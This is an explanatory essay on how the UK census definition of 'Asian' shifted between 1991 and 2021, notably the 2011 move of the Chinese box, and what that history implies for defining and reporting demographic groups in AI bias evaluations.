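# What the changing "Asian" category in UK censuses shows about reporting demographic groups in AI bias evaluations

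## What a census ethnicity question and an AI bias evaluation each measure

The United Kingdom holds a census every ten years, and since 1991 the form in Great Britain has asked people for their ethnic group. Statisticians publish the totals under broad categories, including "Asian", but that category has not always covered the same people. In England and Wales, it excluded residents of Chinese background in 2001 and has included them since 2011.

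AI bias evaluations use some of the same group names as the census. They test whether an AI system's errors or outputs differ between groups of people, and often report a figure for each group, such as one error rate for white people and another for Asian people. As in the census, "Asian" covers different people in different tests. If its meaning changes between two reports, a change in the result is hard to interpret, a problem census users have had for decades. What a reader can conclude depends on what each figure measures and how people come to be counted in it.

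### From an idea to a published figure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes or hair, and whether standing height is the right measure for someone who uses a wheelchair. But once someone has made those decisions, the average of many readings with an accurate ruler will be close to the person's true height. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, can't be observed directly. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income or education, and their choices affect who is rated high or low.

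Ethnic group is socially defined, unlike height. The Government Statistical Service's *Ethnicity harmonised standard* (2011), which sets out a common question for official surveys, acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what constitutes an ethnic group". It involves ancestry, culture, religion, language, physical appearance and how people see themselves. Data in Government's *Asking people about their ethnicity* (2021) gives this as a reason why ethnicity is harder to ask about than age or country of birth. As the Government Analysis Function's *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard* describes, statisticians compromise by offering a few broad groups and letting people choose the closest one.

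Four steps lead from the loose idea to the number in a table, in a census and in an AI test alike:

1. The concept: what the office or the tester means by an ethnic group.
2. The list of categories: the options on offer.
3. The rule of assignment: who picks the option for each person, and what happens to answers that fit none of them.
4. The published total: which options go together, and under what name. In an AI test the figure at this step is usually an error rate and not a head count.

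Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a similar ladder for evaluating generative AI, taken from the social sciences. It runs from a "background concept" through an explicit definition and a measuring instrument to the measurements. One of their examples is a test for text that demeans social groups, where evaluators must choose which groups to consider before they can count anything. They want definitions debated separately from instruments, so that people other than engineers can join the debate about definitions. They do not discuss censuses, but splitting the middle of their ladder into a list and a rule suits ethnic categories, because either can change without the other.

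The standard question for England has five tick-boxes under the heading "Asian / Asian British": Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese, and any other Asian background. The census office usually treats each tick-box as one detailed group, the finest level at which it keeps results, and adds these groups together to get the total for the heading. Respondents who tick the last box can also give a write-in, an answer in their own words. The office then decides which group the write-in belongs to, and the respondent never sees that decision. Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016), in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, give an example from the Black heading. If someone writes "Nigerian" in the box for other Black backgrounds, the office moves the answer to African, but it leaves "American" in the original group.

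Under the standard, the options people choose from can differ from the groups they are counted in. Interviewers cannot show a card over the telephone, so they ask the question in two stages. In the version for England, the first stage offers "Chinese" as a separate choice alongside "Asian / Asian British", but the output table puts Chinese under the Asian heading. A respondent who chooses "Chinese" over "Asian / Asian British" is therefore still counted in the Asian total.

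### Who decides

The census ethnicity question has relied on self-identification from the start, meaning that people choose their own group. Baroness Hooper, the health minister who took the 1991 census order through the House of Lords, told peers that people should give whichever answer they thought correct, whether "white" or "Chinese" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1989). The Government Statistical Service likewise tells interviewers not to substitute their own judgement.

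Under ascription, by contrast, another person or a program assigns the group. From 1971 until well into the 1980s, interviewers for Britain's General Household Survey recorded whether respondents were White or "coloured", and often guessed a child's ethnicity from the parents, according to *50 years of collecting ethnicity data* (2019). The United States census moved from interviewers' judgements to self-identification in 1960. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) treats that move as a change in what the statistic measured, from how people looked to how they saw themselves. It is also one of the few papers to connect census categories directly with the testing of algorithms.

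The Race Disparity Unit was the part of the UK government that published figures on ethnic disparities. Its *Differences in the quality of ethnicity data* (2021) includes a comparison of defendants' own answers with the ethnicity recorded by a police officer or administrator, using court records for 2010 to 2014. The two agreed for 98% of people who called themselves White, 96% of those who called themselves Black and 90% of those who called themselves Asian. Of people who gave a Mixed identity, 64% were recorded as Black. Of those who answered Chinese or Other, 38% were recorded as Other, 36% as White and 12% as Asian.

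Some of that disagreement comes from the categories used. The officers' data ended up in four categories, none of them Mixed, so an officer's record could not match the answer of someone who reported a mixed background. The 90% figure also uses a narrow definition of "Asian". Officers chose from a list with separate entries for "Asian" and "Chinese, Japanese, or South East Asian", and the self-reported data put Chinese with Other.

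The Race Disparity Unit regards third-party reports of ethnicity as generally poorer data than self-reports, and assumes they get worse the less the third party knows about the person. It would trust a relative over an officer who met the person briefly, and the officer over an analyst guessing from a surname. That ranking is fair if the aim is to recover what people would have said about themselves, but that isn't always the aim. Hanna and colleagues distinguish several things that "race" can refer to, including the box a person ticks and the race others take the person to be, and they match each to the outcomes it suits. The ticked box suits studies of population change or disease rates. The onlooker's impression is a better measure for studying racial profiling, because the onlooker acts on that impression.

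AI evaluators face the same choice, often with fewer options. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that a tester who reuses an existing collection of images may have no group labels and no way to contact the people shown. Crowdworkers or another AI system then have to infer the labels, which risks errors and raises an ethical question about imposing labels on people.

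### The same answer and the right answer

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is whether the same question put to the same person twice gives the same answer, from validity, which is whether the answer measures what the researcher means to measure. A ruler with its first inch sawn off is reliable but not valid, because it gives the same wrong height every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on the use of language models to judge other models, distinguishes the two by type of error, with random error reducing reliability and systematic error reducing validity. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree.

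Simpson and colleagues tested the reliability of the census question using a study that links the census answers of about 1% of the population of England and Wales. Of the 10,243 people in the sample recorded as Indian in 2001, 9,033 (88%) were recorded as Indian again in 2011. For the "Other Asian" group, the figure was only 1,007 of 2,016 (50%). About 540 of the people recorded as Indian in 2001 were recorded as Other Asian in 2011, and about 95% of the 2001 Indian group were still under the Asian heading in 2011. A broad group can therefore be more stable than the detailed groups within it.

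An answer that changes over time is not necessarily a mistake, because people change. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, adults get shorter with age, so two correct height measurements taken decades apart will differ. Simpson and colleagues think lasting changes of identity explain rather little of the instability in ethnicity answers. They attribute part of it to new question wording, household members answering for one another, and the office filling gaps and coding write-in answers. They attribute most of the rest to people whose sense of themselves does not closely fit any of the boxes.

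A total can change when its definition changes, even if every respondent answers reliably. If the same people tick "Chinese" at every census but the census office prints that box under a different heading, the figure for "Asian" changes although nobody has changed an answer. Whether the new figure is more valid than the old one depends on what the figure is for.

### Why Britain began to ask

Before 1991 the census had no ethnicity question, so officials used birthplace instead. The 1981 estimates classified whole households by where in the Commonwealth the head of the household was born. Birthplace was a poor substitute, partly because many people born in India or the West Indies were White. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee argued for a direct question, and the government accepted that the case was good in principle. Departments and local and health authorities then confirmed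 that they needed the information, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1988) on its plans for the 1991 census.

Ministers said in Hansard (1989) that figures from the ethnicity question would help central and local government and health authorities allocate money and plan services, and help employers and service providers find and tackle racial disadvantage. The preface to the questions on the form, which Baroness Hooper summarised in Hansard (1991), also mentioned discrimination and the monitoring of policies against it. A voluntary trial in April 1989 had eased the main worry, that people would refuse to answer. Fewer than one household in 200 declined to take part because of the question, although one in five black respondents objected to it when prompted, compared with one in 20 white and Asian respondents.

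Lord Monson objected that the categories did not correspond to real peoples. He said that Bengalis in Bangladesh were ethnically identical to their cousins in Calcutta, yet the form put them in separate categories while grouping many different peoples as Indian. Hooper replied that the definition had to serve the question's purpose, which was to find social disadvantage so that the government could act on it. Monson's point is hard to dispute as ethnology. But a category that groups Punjabis with Tamils may be good enough to show whether employers turn Indians away, and still be useless to a hospital deciding which interpreters to hire.

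Peers also saw the difficulty of comparing figures over time. Lord Bonham-Carter wanted figures that could show change from decade to decade, and thought a margin of 5% was good enough for most uses. Lord Ennals asked whether decades could be compared if people had become more willing to call themselves black, and Bonham-Carter would not give "an absolute answer".

### What a bias evaluation reports

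Barocas and colleagues use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for a test that reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They explain the need for it with a test set of 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90% overall, and that score alone doesn't show the failure on group B. Their term covers only performance, not stereotyped or demeaning output, which is a different kind of harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) also separates unequal performance from biased associations.

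Suppose a system checks whether a selfie matches a passport photograph. It wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine applicants in group A and 6% of those in group B. An evaluator can report the disparity as the difference between the two rates or as their ratio. The figures below are invented.

| What the report counts | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
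| Correct acceptances | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 0.96 |
| Wrong rejections after an update | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |

The first two rows describe the same system and the same people. Failures are three times as common in group B, but the two groups' success rates are almost equal. The update in the last row halves the difference between the groups without changing the ratio. Whether the bias has shrunk therefore depends on the measure, even when the group definitions stay the same.

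Two ethnic disparities can be similar in percentage points but differ as ratios. *Using relative likelihoods to compare ethnic disparities* (2020), from the UK government's Race Disparity Unit, includes an example. It reports that 79.2% of Indian people and 74.8% of White British people had confidence in their local police, while 15.5% of Indian students and 11.0% of White British students got at least three A grades at A level, the school-leaving examinations. The gaps are nearly equal, at 4.4 and 4.5 percentage points, but the ratios are 1.06 and 1.41, because the same gap is proportionally larger when the outcome is rarer.

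*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that speech technology evaluations with more than two groups most commonly list a score for each group. Some evaluators instead report only the largest gap between any two groups, a number that depends on how finely they have divided people up.

The Race Disparity Unit's comparison also uses "Asian" for two different sets of people. It reports that Asian people were 1.04 times as likely as White people to have confidence in the police, and that Asian students were exactly as likely as White students to get three A grades. The police figures count Chinese people as Asian, but the A-level data put Chinese students in a separate group, according to a note under the chart. Those Chinese students were about twice as likely as White students to get three A grades.

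## How the UK census has defined "Asian" since 1991

The narrower of those two uses of "Asian" matches the 2001 census form for England and Wales, and the wider matches the 2011 form. The table tracks the main answer options across the forms used in Great Britain since 1991 and two from Northern Ireland.

| Census | Heading with the word "Asian" | Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi | Chinese | Other Asian answers |
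|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Great Britain | None | Separate boxes | Separate box | Write-in at "Any other ethnic group" |
| 2001, England and Wales | Asian or Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under "Chinese or other ethnic group" | Write-in under either heading |
| 2001, Scotland | Asian, Asian Scottish or Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |
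| 2001, Northern Ireland | None | Separate groups | Separate group | "Other Asian" in the published table |
| 2011, England and Wales | Asian/Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |
| 2011, Scotland | Asian, Asian Scottish or Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |
| 2021, England | Asian or Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |
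| 2021, Wales | Asian, Asian Welsh or Asian British | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |
| 2021, Northern Ireland | None | Indian box only | Separate box | Filipino box, or write-in |
| 2022, Scotland | Asian, Scottish Asian or British Asian | Under the Asian heading | Under the Asian heading | Write-in under the Asian heading |

Public Health Scotland publishes a similar chart, ScotPHO's *Ethnic minorities*, and describes the matches between one census and another as approximate.

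### 1991: a list without headings

The 1991 form offered nine options in a single list: White, three Black options, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese, and "Any other ethnic group", with space for a description. The list, reproduced in *50 years of collecting ethnicity data*, did not include the word "Asian". Yet the published results included a group called "Other Asian", which statisticians built afterwards from people's write-ins. *The utility and validity for public health of ethnicity categorisation* (Aspinall, 2011) calls it "a manufactured output category". Anyone who wanted a total for all Asian people had to choose which groups to add up, and the form did not indicate whether to include Chinese.

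The anthropologist Ballard, in *Negotiating Race and Ethnicity*, describes the ethnicity question as a pragmatic compromise. The public had argued at length about whether to ask it but had hardly discussed what ethnicity meant. Nearly everyone assumed that it was aimed at people whose skin colour marked them out, so Irish and Jewish residents had no box of their own. Many of them preferred this, because Jewish memories of the Holocaust were still vivid and the conflict in Northern Ireland had made Irish Catholics in Britain wary of official attention. Since the question was meant to find likely victims of colour discrimination, it didn't need a heading that grouped Indians with Chinese people or separated them.

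### 2001: two official meanings in one state

The 2001 form for England and Wales had sixteen ethnic group boxes. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census there, grouped them under five headings to help people navigate them, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Final recommended questions for the 2011 Census in England and Wales* (2009). The instructions were to choose one section, from A to E, then tick a box within it to indicate "cultural background". Section C was "Asian or Asian British", with boxes for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and "Any other Asian background". Section E was "Chinese or other ethnic group".

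The headings may have begun as a way to help people find the box that described them, but people now had to decide whether they were "Asian" before they reached it. The phrase "Asian British" came partly from the public. Aspinall traces it to write-in answers in the 1991 census, where it was less common than "black British".

Some people who had previously ticked a more specific box also chose the new one for other Asian backgrounds. Of those recorded as Indian in 1991, 4.4% moved to "Other Asian" in 2001, more than moved to any other group. The figure was 3.1% for people recorded as Pakistani and 1.5% for those recorded as Bangladeshi.

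Scotland's form that year put Chinese under "Asian, Asian Scottish or Asian British", between Bangladeshi and "Any other Asian background". The Scottish Government's *Data collection and publication*, guidance for public bodies, reproduces the full question. Aspinall attributes the choice to advice from Raj Bhopal, a professor at the University of Edinburgh. As a result, on the same census day, the official "Asian" category included Chinese residents of Edinburgh but not those of Newcastle.

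Scotland's 2001 census form included Chinese people under its Asian heading, which made the group about 30% larger than it would have been under the English form's definition. The Scottish Government's *Analysis of Ethnicity in the 2001 Census* (2004) gives 15,037 Indian, 31,793 Pakistani, 1,981 Bangladeshi and 16,310 Chinese residents, and 6,196 from other Asian backgrounds. The total is 71,317 with Chinese residents included and 55,007 without them.

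But Scotland's statisticians did not use the form's definition in their tables. They labelled the 6,196 people "Other South Asian", although the box was for people of any other Asian background. In National Records of Scotland's list of output groups, Chinese comes after the Black groups rather than with Indian and Pakistani.

The detailed codes for write-in answers, which all the UK census offices shared, make a similar division. Kashmiri, Sri Lankan, Tamil and "Other Asian" have numbers in the forties and fifties, near Indian. Vietnamese, Japanese, Filipino and Malaysian have numbers in the eighties, near Chinese and "Any other group". The code numbers alone don't establish which total an answer was counted in, but whoever drew up the list evidently thought of "Asian" as centred on the Indian subcontinent.

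Northern Ireland had no Asian heading. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2004) lists 4,145 Chinese residents in 2001, against 2,679 in the Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and "Other Asian" groups together. An Asian total for Northern Ireland would therefore have been about two and a half times as large with Chinese residents as without them.

### Why the Chinese box moved in 2011

ONS moved the Chinese box early in its testing for the 2011 census, mainly because of how people who were not Chinese had answered in 2001. A Japanese resident of England could reasonably have written "Japanese" under "Any other Asian background", in a section whose named boxes all referred to the Indian subcontinent, or under "Any other", in a section whose heading began with the word "Chinese". People from the same country chose differently. The UK Statistics Authority paper charts where four groups wrote their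 answers, and the chart appears to show the following counts.

| Write-in answer, 2001 | Under the Asian heading | Under "Chinese or other ethnic group" | Share under the Asian heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22,019 | 10,616 | 67% |
| Japanese | 12,260 | 20,977 | 37% |
| Malaysian | 7,006 | 2,049 | 77% |
| Vietnamese | 1,940 | 14,469 | 12% |

A statistician counting Japanese residents had to combine figures from two broad groups. Because of this split, the 2001 heading also did not quite mean "South Asian" in practice. If ONS left these answers where people had written them, its Asian total included about 43,000 people from the four groups and left out about 48,000 others with the same origins.

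ONS estimated that the Chinese population of England and Wales, which was 227,000 in 2001, had grown by 147,000 by 2006, faster than any other group. "Any other Asian background" grew second fastest, by more than 9% a year, and much of that growth came from migration from the Philippines.

ONS consulted census users between December 2006 and March 2007. Some objected to adding Chinese to the "Asian" category, saying that people generally understood "Asian" to mean South Asian. They warned that the change would hinder comparison with 2001 and make the category too broad to mean anything. Others supported it. "Asian or Asian British" was the least widely accepted of the five headings, with 71% of respondents finding it acceptable, compared with 84% for "White". Among experts, community organisations and interest groups, only 54% found it acceptable.

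The consultation also asked whether users needed to compare the two censuses. Of the respondents, 67% needed to compare individual boxes and 53% needed to compare the broad headings. ONS cited the 53% figure to support the move, along with its existing advice against publishing a combined Asian figure. But among local and regional governments that responded, which use these numbers to plan services, 79% needed to compare the headings.

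The direct tests of the new layout varied a good deal in strength. ONS ran cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question and why they answer as they do. On this point the paper reports the reaction of one Chinese respondent, who was pleased to find the Chinese box under the Asian heading because questionnaires often assume that Asian means Indian or Pakistani. The respondent called the box a "perfect" description. This reaction shows that the new position could please someone, but it also supports the objectors' account of how people in Britain normally used the word "Asian".

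For the much larger 2007 Census Test, ONS sent the draft form to 100,000 households in Bath and North East Somerset, Camden, Carmarthenshire, Liverpool and Stoke-on-Trent. About 500 people wrote in Filipino, Japanese, Malaysian or Vietnamese, and the great majority did so under the Asian heading. In three of the four groups, fewer than five people wrote their answer under "other".

This is the best evidence for the move, and the effect is too large to dismiss as chance. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the 2001 figures cover all of England and Wales, while the 2007 figures come from people living in five places six years later. ONS ran a better-controlled test of another proposed change, adding a box for Kashmiris. In July 2009 it posted 27,000 questionnaires to areas with large Kashmiri populations, half with the box and half without. The case for moving the Chinese box includes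 no such test.

ONS also wanted to know whether Chinese people would still tick "Chinese" once the box had moved. It found eight people in its long-running study of linked census records who had identified as Chinese in 2001 and had also answered the 2007 test. All eight identified as Chinese again. That is somewhat reassuring, but eight people are too few to rule out a substantial problem. If three in ten Chinese people had changed their answer because of the new layout, a random sample of eight would still have shown no change about 6% of the time.

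The paper's summary and detailed discussion appear to conflict on comparability. The summary states that none of the recommended changes is expected to have a large impact, while the discussion states that the "Asian" and "Asian other" populations of 2001 and 2011 "will not be comparable". Both statements can be true if the summary refers only to individual boxes, but someone who read only the summary would miss the break in the Asian total.

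The change to the Chinese box also affected the mixed category "White and Asian", which has no definition of its own and so depends on what "Asian" means elsewhere on the form. ONS expected that some people with one white and one Chinese parent would have chosen "Any other Mixed background" in 2001 but would now choose "White and Asian". Some people with East Asian ancestry had probably already chosen "White and Asian" in 2001, since 5% of that group were born in East Asia, compared with 7% in South Asia.

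ONS also added an Arab box, under "Other ethnic group". Much of the Arab world is in Asia, but in 2001 its emigrants had no obvious place on the form, and 82% of people born in Iraq ticked one of the "Other" options. The new box gave Arabs from western Asia a clear place, outside the Asian heading. Aspinall explains that ONS scored 22 candidate groups for the two new boxes, and that Arab and "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" scored highest. The check on linked records was even smaller than for Chinese, with only four people who ticked "Arab" in the 2007 test, all of whom had written "Arab" in 2001.

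### Does "Asian" mean South Asian?

Ordinary British usage supported the objectors of 2007, but not everyone it described as "Asian" accepted the label. *Reviewing politics* (2008), a New Statesman essay on Birmingham, argued that no "Asian community" existed there. The city had Kashmiri Pakistanis in Sparkbrook, Bengalis in Perry Barr and Hindus in Sutton Coldfield, for whom Asia was "a continent, not an identity". On this view, the British had imposed the label on migrants from the subcontinent after they arrived. If that is right, the narrow meaning does not necessarily reflect how people see themselves any better than the wide one does. Its advantage is that it picks out people with overlapping histories of migration.

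Testing before the 2001 census counted against using the more exact label "South Asian". Aspinall reports that people with origins in the Indian subcontinent did not understand the term and thought it referred to South East Asia. A geographically accurate heading can therefore lead people to the wrong part of the form.

Aspinall himself mostly criticises the categories for what they hide. He warns against the "fallacy of homogeneity", the assumption that people in one category are alike in ways that matter to health. He records the Chinese category's move without objecting to it. In *Do the ‘Asian’ categories in the British censuses* (2012), he asks whether the census adequately captures people with origins in the Indian subcontinent. The number of Sri Lankans had grown considerably, but they had no box of their own and appeared only in a residual group. Kashmiris had sought a box for 2011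 and failed to get one. He noted in his 2011 article that Filipinos, whom the government then put at 250,000, had no box either.

That article also offers a way to judge the two definitions, although Aspinall does not apply it to the Asian heading himself. A good category is sensitive (it includes most of the people it is meant to include) and specific (it excludes most others). By this test, which heading is better depends on whom the user wants to count. A hospital might want to estimate how many local people have ancestry in the subcontinent, because of their higher risk of some disease. The 2011 heading would be less specific for this than the 2001 one, because it includes everyone who ticks "Chinese". For a charity that wants to count everyone with family origins in East, South East or South Asia, the 2001 heading would not be sensitive enough, since it excludes Chinese people and most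 of those who wrote in "Vietnamese".

Users who need the narrow group can add up the counts for the Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi boxes, which have been on every form in Great Britain since 1991. But that total omits Sri Lankans, and Indians who tick "Any other Asian background".

### New wording in 2021 and 2022

The most recent censuses kept the Chinese box in the same place but changed the wording around it. In England, the heading returned to its 2001 wording, "Asian or Asian British", but now includes Chinese. A researcher who matched the 2001 census to the latest one by heading would therefore treat two different groups of people as the same.

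In Wales the heading became "Asian, Asian Welsh or Asian British". This gave people in Wales another way to describe themselves without changing which boxes counted as Asian. The Government Statistical Service (2025) published a consultation document in October 2025 that implied England and Wales had used the same Asian heading, and corrected it in December.

Scotland also reworded its heading, which had stayed "Asian, Asian Scottish or Asian British" in 2011. *The Census (Scotland) Order 2020* (2020) changed it to "Asian, Scottish Asian or British Asian" for the 2022 census. The individual options follow the same pattern, for example "Chinese, Scottish Chinese or British Chinese". Scotland also lists Pakistani before Indian, while England and Wales list Indian first.

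Northern Ireland's 2021 census form differed most from those of the other UK nations. It had boxes for Indian, Chinese and Filipino, but none for Pakistani or Bangladeshi, and no Asian heading (Government Statistical Service consultation page, 2025). According to the Government Statistical Service's review of write-in answers, 4,449 people ticked "Filipino" and 1,599 wrote in "Pakistani". In England, the form has a box for Pakistani, but Filipinos must write in their answer.

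Even so, Northern Ireland publishes an Asian total. The UK Data Service's *Northern Ireland Census 2021* (2023) sorts every detailed answer into one of five groups: White, Asian, Black, Mixed and Other. In 2021 Northern Ireland's census office created an Asian group that was not on the form, roughly as its counterparts in Great Britain had done with "Other Asian" in 1991. Such groups are easy to revise. For example, the office counted Irish Travellers as White in 2011 and as Other in 2021.

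### Plans for 2031

Officials have not yet settled the 2031 ethnicity question. They are first rewriting the harmonised standard, and they expect the census in England and Wales to follow it. Scotland and Northern Ireland will consider the standard but may adopt their own versions.

The Government Analysis Function published the emerging design in June 2025. The design keeps the five broad groups, including Asian, and the Function promises to keep them comparable with earlier censuses. People would probably be able to select more than one answer, and would see every detailed option whichever broad group they had picked. At present, someone who chooses "Asian" in the two-stage question never sees "Roma". The options would be in alphabetical order, and a single write-in space would replace the five "other" boxes.

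The consultation on new boxes ran from October 2025 to February 2026, alongside a wider one on topics for the next census, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Work leading to the Census 2031 recommendation*. It drew 1,433 responses, 1,320 of them from individuals, and requests for more than 180 additional groups. On 9 October 2026 the Government Statistical Service announced which of these groups had scored well enough to go forward: Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali and Ukrainian, along with separate boxes for Gypsies and for Irish Travellers. The next stage tests whether the public finds the options acceptable, but passing does not guarantee a place.

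Filipino and Sri Lankan are not on that list but may still get a box, because the statisticians are also considering frequent write-in answers. Filipino was among the five most common write-in answers in four of the eleven datasets they reviewed, and Sri Lankan in two. They do not plan to remove any existing box, including Chinese.

In the Government Statistical Service's *April 2026 update* (2026), officials still expected to publish the new standard for online forms by the end of 2026. They now plan to publish it in spring 2027.

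The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS responds to ONS consultations on ethnicity standards and Census 2031* argues that adding options is not enough and calls for a review that starts from first principles and draws on the experience of ethnic minorities. It also warns against pursuing harmonisation for its own sake.

The shortlist raises the same kind of difficulty as the Chinese box. Many Sikhs now tick "Indian" and so count as Asian. If a Sikh box were placed outside the Asian heading and some of them ticked only that box, the Asian total would fall without any change in the population. Kurds come from a region that is mostly in western Asia, and officials would have to decide whether to group them with Arabs under "Other" or with Indians and Chinese under "Asian". If people could give multiple answers, officials would also have to decide whether to count someone who selects both "Asian"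 and "White" once under Mixed or once under each. Keeping the five groups comparable, as promised, will depend on rules that officials have yet to publish.

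## How the 2011 change altered the reported figures

The published Asian share of the population of England and Wales was 4.4% in 2001, 7.5% in 2011 and 9.3% in 2021. Some of the rise between 2001 and 2011 came from ONS moving the Chinese tick-box into the Asian category, which it did mainly so that other people of East Asian origin would know where to answer. Statisticians call a change in definition like this a break in series, and readers cannot directly compare the figures before and after it. ONS published a separate count for each tick-box in 2001 and 2011, so readers can calculate the size of the break.

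### The same censuses under two definitions

The ONS article *Who are the 'Other' ethnic groups?* (Gardener and Connolly, 2005) reports 2,273,737 people under the Asian heading in 2001 and another 226,948 Chinese people outside it, in a population of 52.0 million. Including the Chinese group raises the Asian share from 4.4% to 4.8%. For 2011, the government's statistics website Ethnicity facts and figures lists 4,213,531 Asian people, of whom 393,141 were Chinese. Excluding the Chinese group lowers the share from 7.5% to 6.8%.

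| Who counts as Asian | 2001 | 2011 | Rise in share | Growth in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published: Chinese people only in 2011 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 3.1 points | 85% |
| Chinese people in both years | 4.8% | 7.5% | 2.7 points | 68% |
| Chinese people in neither year | 4.4% | 6.8% | 2.4 points | 68% |

The published rise compares a 2011 share that includes Chinese people with a 2001 share that doesn't, so it is too large by 0.4 or 0.7 percentage points, depending on which definition is applied to both years. The new definition adds the Chinese share for 2001 (0.4%) to the 2001 figure, while the old one removes the Chinese share for 2011 (0.7%) from the 2011 figure. Neither correction is more accurate, because the first measures the change for all five Asian groups and the second measures it for the four groups other than Chinese.

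The Asian population grew by 68% under either definition, whereas comparing the two published totals gives 85%. The two corrected figures agree because the Chinese population grew by 73%, about as fast as the rest. If it had not grown at all, the increase would have been 62% under the new definition and still 68% under the old one. As with gaps in error rates, the difference and the ratio can behave quite differently on the same data.

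Owen (1992), in *Ethnic Minorities in Great Britain*, gives the counts needed to extend the series back to 1991. That year, England and Wales had 1,447,300 Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people, 192,900 people in the "Other Asian" group and 146,500 Chinese people.

| Census | Published Asian share | With Chinese throughout | Without Chinese throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | No such heading | 3.6% | 3.3% |
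| 2001 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 2011 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

Under the new definition, the Asian share rose by 1.2 percentage points in the 1990s, 2.7 in the 2000s and 1.7 in the 2010s. (The last figure is calculated from the counts; subtracting the rounded percentages gives 1.8.) Growth did slow after 2011, but by less than the published series suggests. In that series, the rise shrank from 3.1 points in the 2000s to 1.7 in the 2010s, a fall of 45%, compared with 36% when the new definition is used for both decades.

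The 1991 row is the least comparable with the others. Simpson and Akinwale (2007), in *Quantifying Stability and Change in Ethnic Group*, explain that the 1991 "Other Asian" group came from people who described unmixed Asian origins in the space for any other ethnic group. By that rule, someone who wrote "Japanese" belonged in it. In 2001 the group consisted mainly of people who had written an answer under the Asian heading. Adding or removing the Chinese count doesn't correct for that difference, so the series is consistent only in how it treats the Chinese box.

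#### The heading that lost the box

Moving the Chinese tick box distorted the figures for the "Other" heading far more than those for the Asian one. "Chinese or other ethnic group" covered 446,702 people in 2001 (0.9% of the population), and "Other ethnic group" covered 563,696 in 2011 (1.0%). Without Chinese people in either year, the group grew from 219,754 to 563,696, more than doubling. It also more than doubled with Chinese people included in both years. The published share barely rose because the 2011 figure excluded Chinese people, who had been the largest part of the 2001 group.

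The make-up of the Asian heading also changed. The combined share of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people fell from 89% in 2001 to 71% in 2011. Adding the Chinese box accounts for less than half of that fall, since the 2011 figure is still only 78% with Chinese people left out. The rest comes from "Other Asian", which more than trebled, from 241,274 people to 835,720. An average for "Asian" people was therefore very nearly an average for three South Asian groups in 2001, but much less so in 2011. By 2021 the three groups' share had risen to 74%.

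### A warning that disappeared

When the Office for National Statistics (2012) published the first ethnicity results, it repeated its earlier warning about comparability and its advice against presenting a combined Asian category. It followed that advice in its commentary on the decade, where it reported that the Indian and Pakistani groups had each grown by about 0.4 million but gave no growth figure for the Asian category as a whole.

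The population page on Ethnicity facts and figures also originally carried the warning, in a note that the Chinese group had moved and that the broad Asian figures for 2001 and 2011 were therefore not directly comparable. The table of change over time listed the detailed groups under the word "Asian" but gave no total for them.

After the 2021 census, the government rewrote the page and added the totals. The revised table on Ethnicity facts and figures gives the Asian share for 2001 as 4.4%, but the five rows below it, for Bangladeshi, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and other Asian people, add up to 4.8%, even when calculated from the exact counts. The 2001 total for "Other" is 0.9%, but the only figure beneath it is 0.4%. Both totals use the groupings from the 2001 form, while the rows are grouped as on the 2011 form.

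The current page on Ethnicity facts and figures has split this into two tables. The five-group table still gives 4.4% for the Asian group in 2001, and the nineteen-group table still lists Chinese, at 0.4%, under Asian. With the total and its parts separated, a reader is less likely to add up the rows and notice the mismatch. The notes on comparability describe only the changes between 2011 and 2021, a new Roma box and a new write-in space under Black African, and do not mention the Chinese box.

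The notes probably omit the 2011 change because whoever updated them described only the changes since the previous census, which is what most readers of a new release need, but the table goes back two censuses. Every number on the page is correct under some definition, but a reader who subtracts 4.4 from 7.5 gets a rise of 3.1 points and can't tell from the notes that it partly reflects a change of definition.

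Another website, A Vision of Britain through Time, recalculates its earlier figures. Its page *England and Wales Country (Dep)* gives 2,500,710 Asian people for 2001, which is within 25 of the ONS total plus the Chinese count, so its series has no jump in 2011. However, this means that two public websites, both using official counts, give Asian populations for the same census that differ by about 227,000 people.

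### The same people, asked twice

Many people ticked different boxes in 2001 and 2011, although the arithmetic so far assumes that everybody would have ticked the same box on either form. The evidence comes from the ONS Longitudinal Study, which links the census records of 1% of the population. Its sample is everyone born on any of four dates in the year, roughly half a million residents at each census. Simpson and colleagues compared the answers of the 419,455 people who appeared in both the 2001 and 2011 samples.

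They found that 4.0% had changed ethnic group between 2001 and 2011, twice the 2.0% who did so between 1991 and 2001. This surprised them, because the form had changed less in the second decade. They attribute part of the increase to the growth of minority groups, whose members change category more often than White people do.

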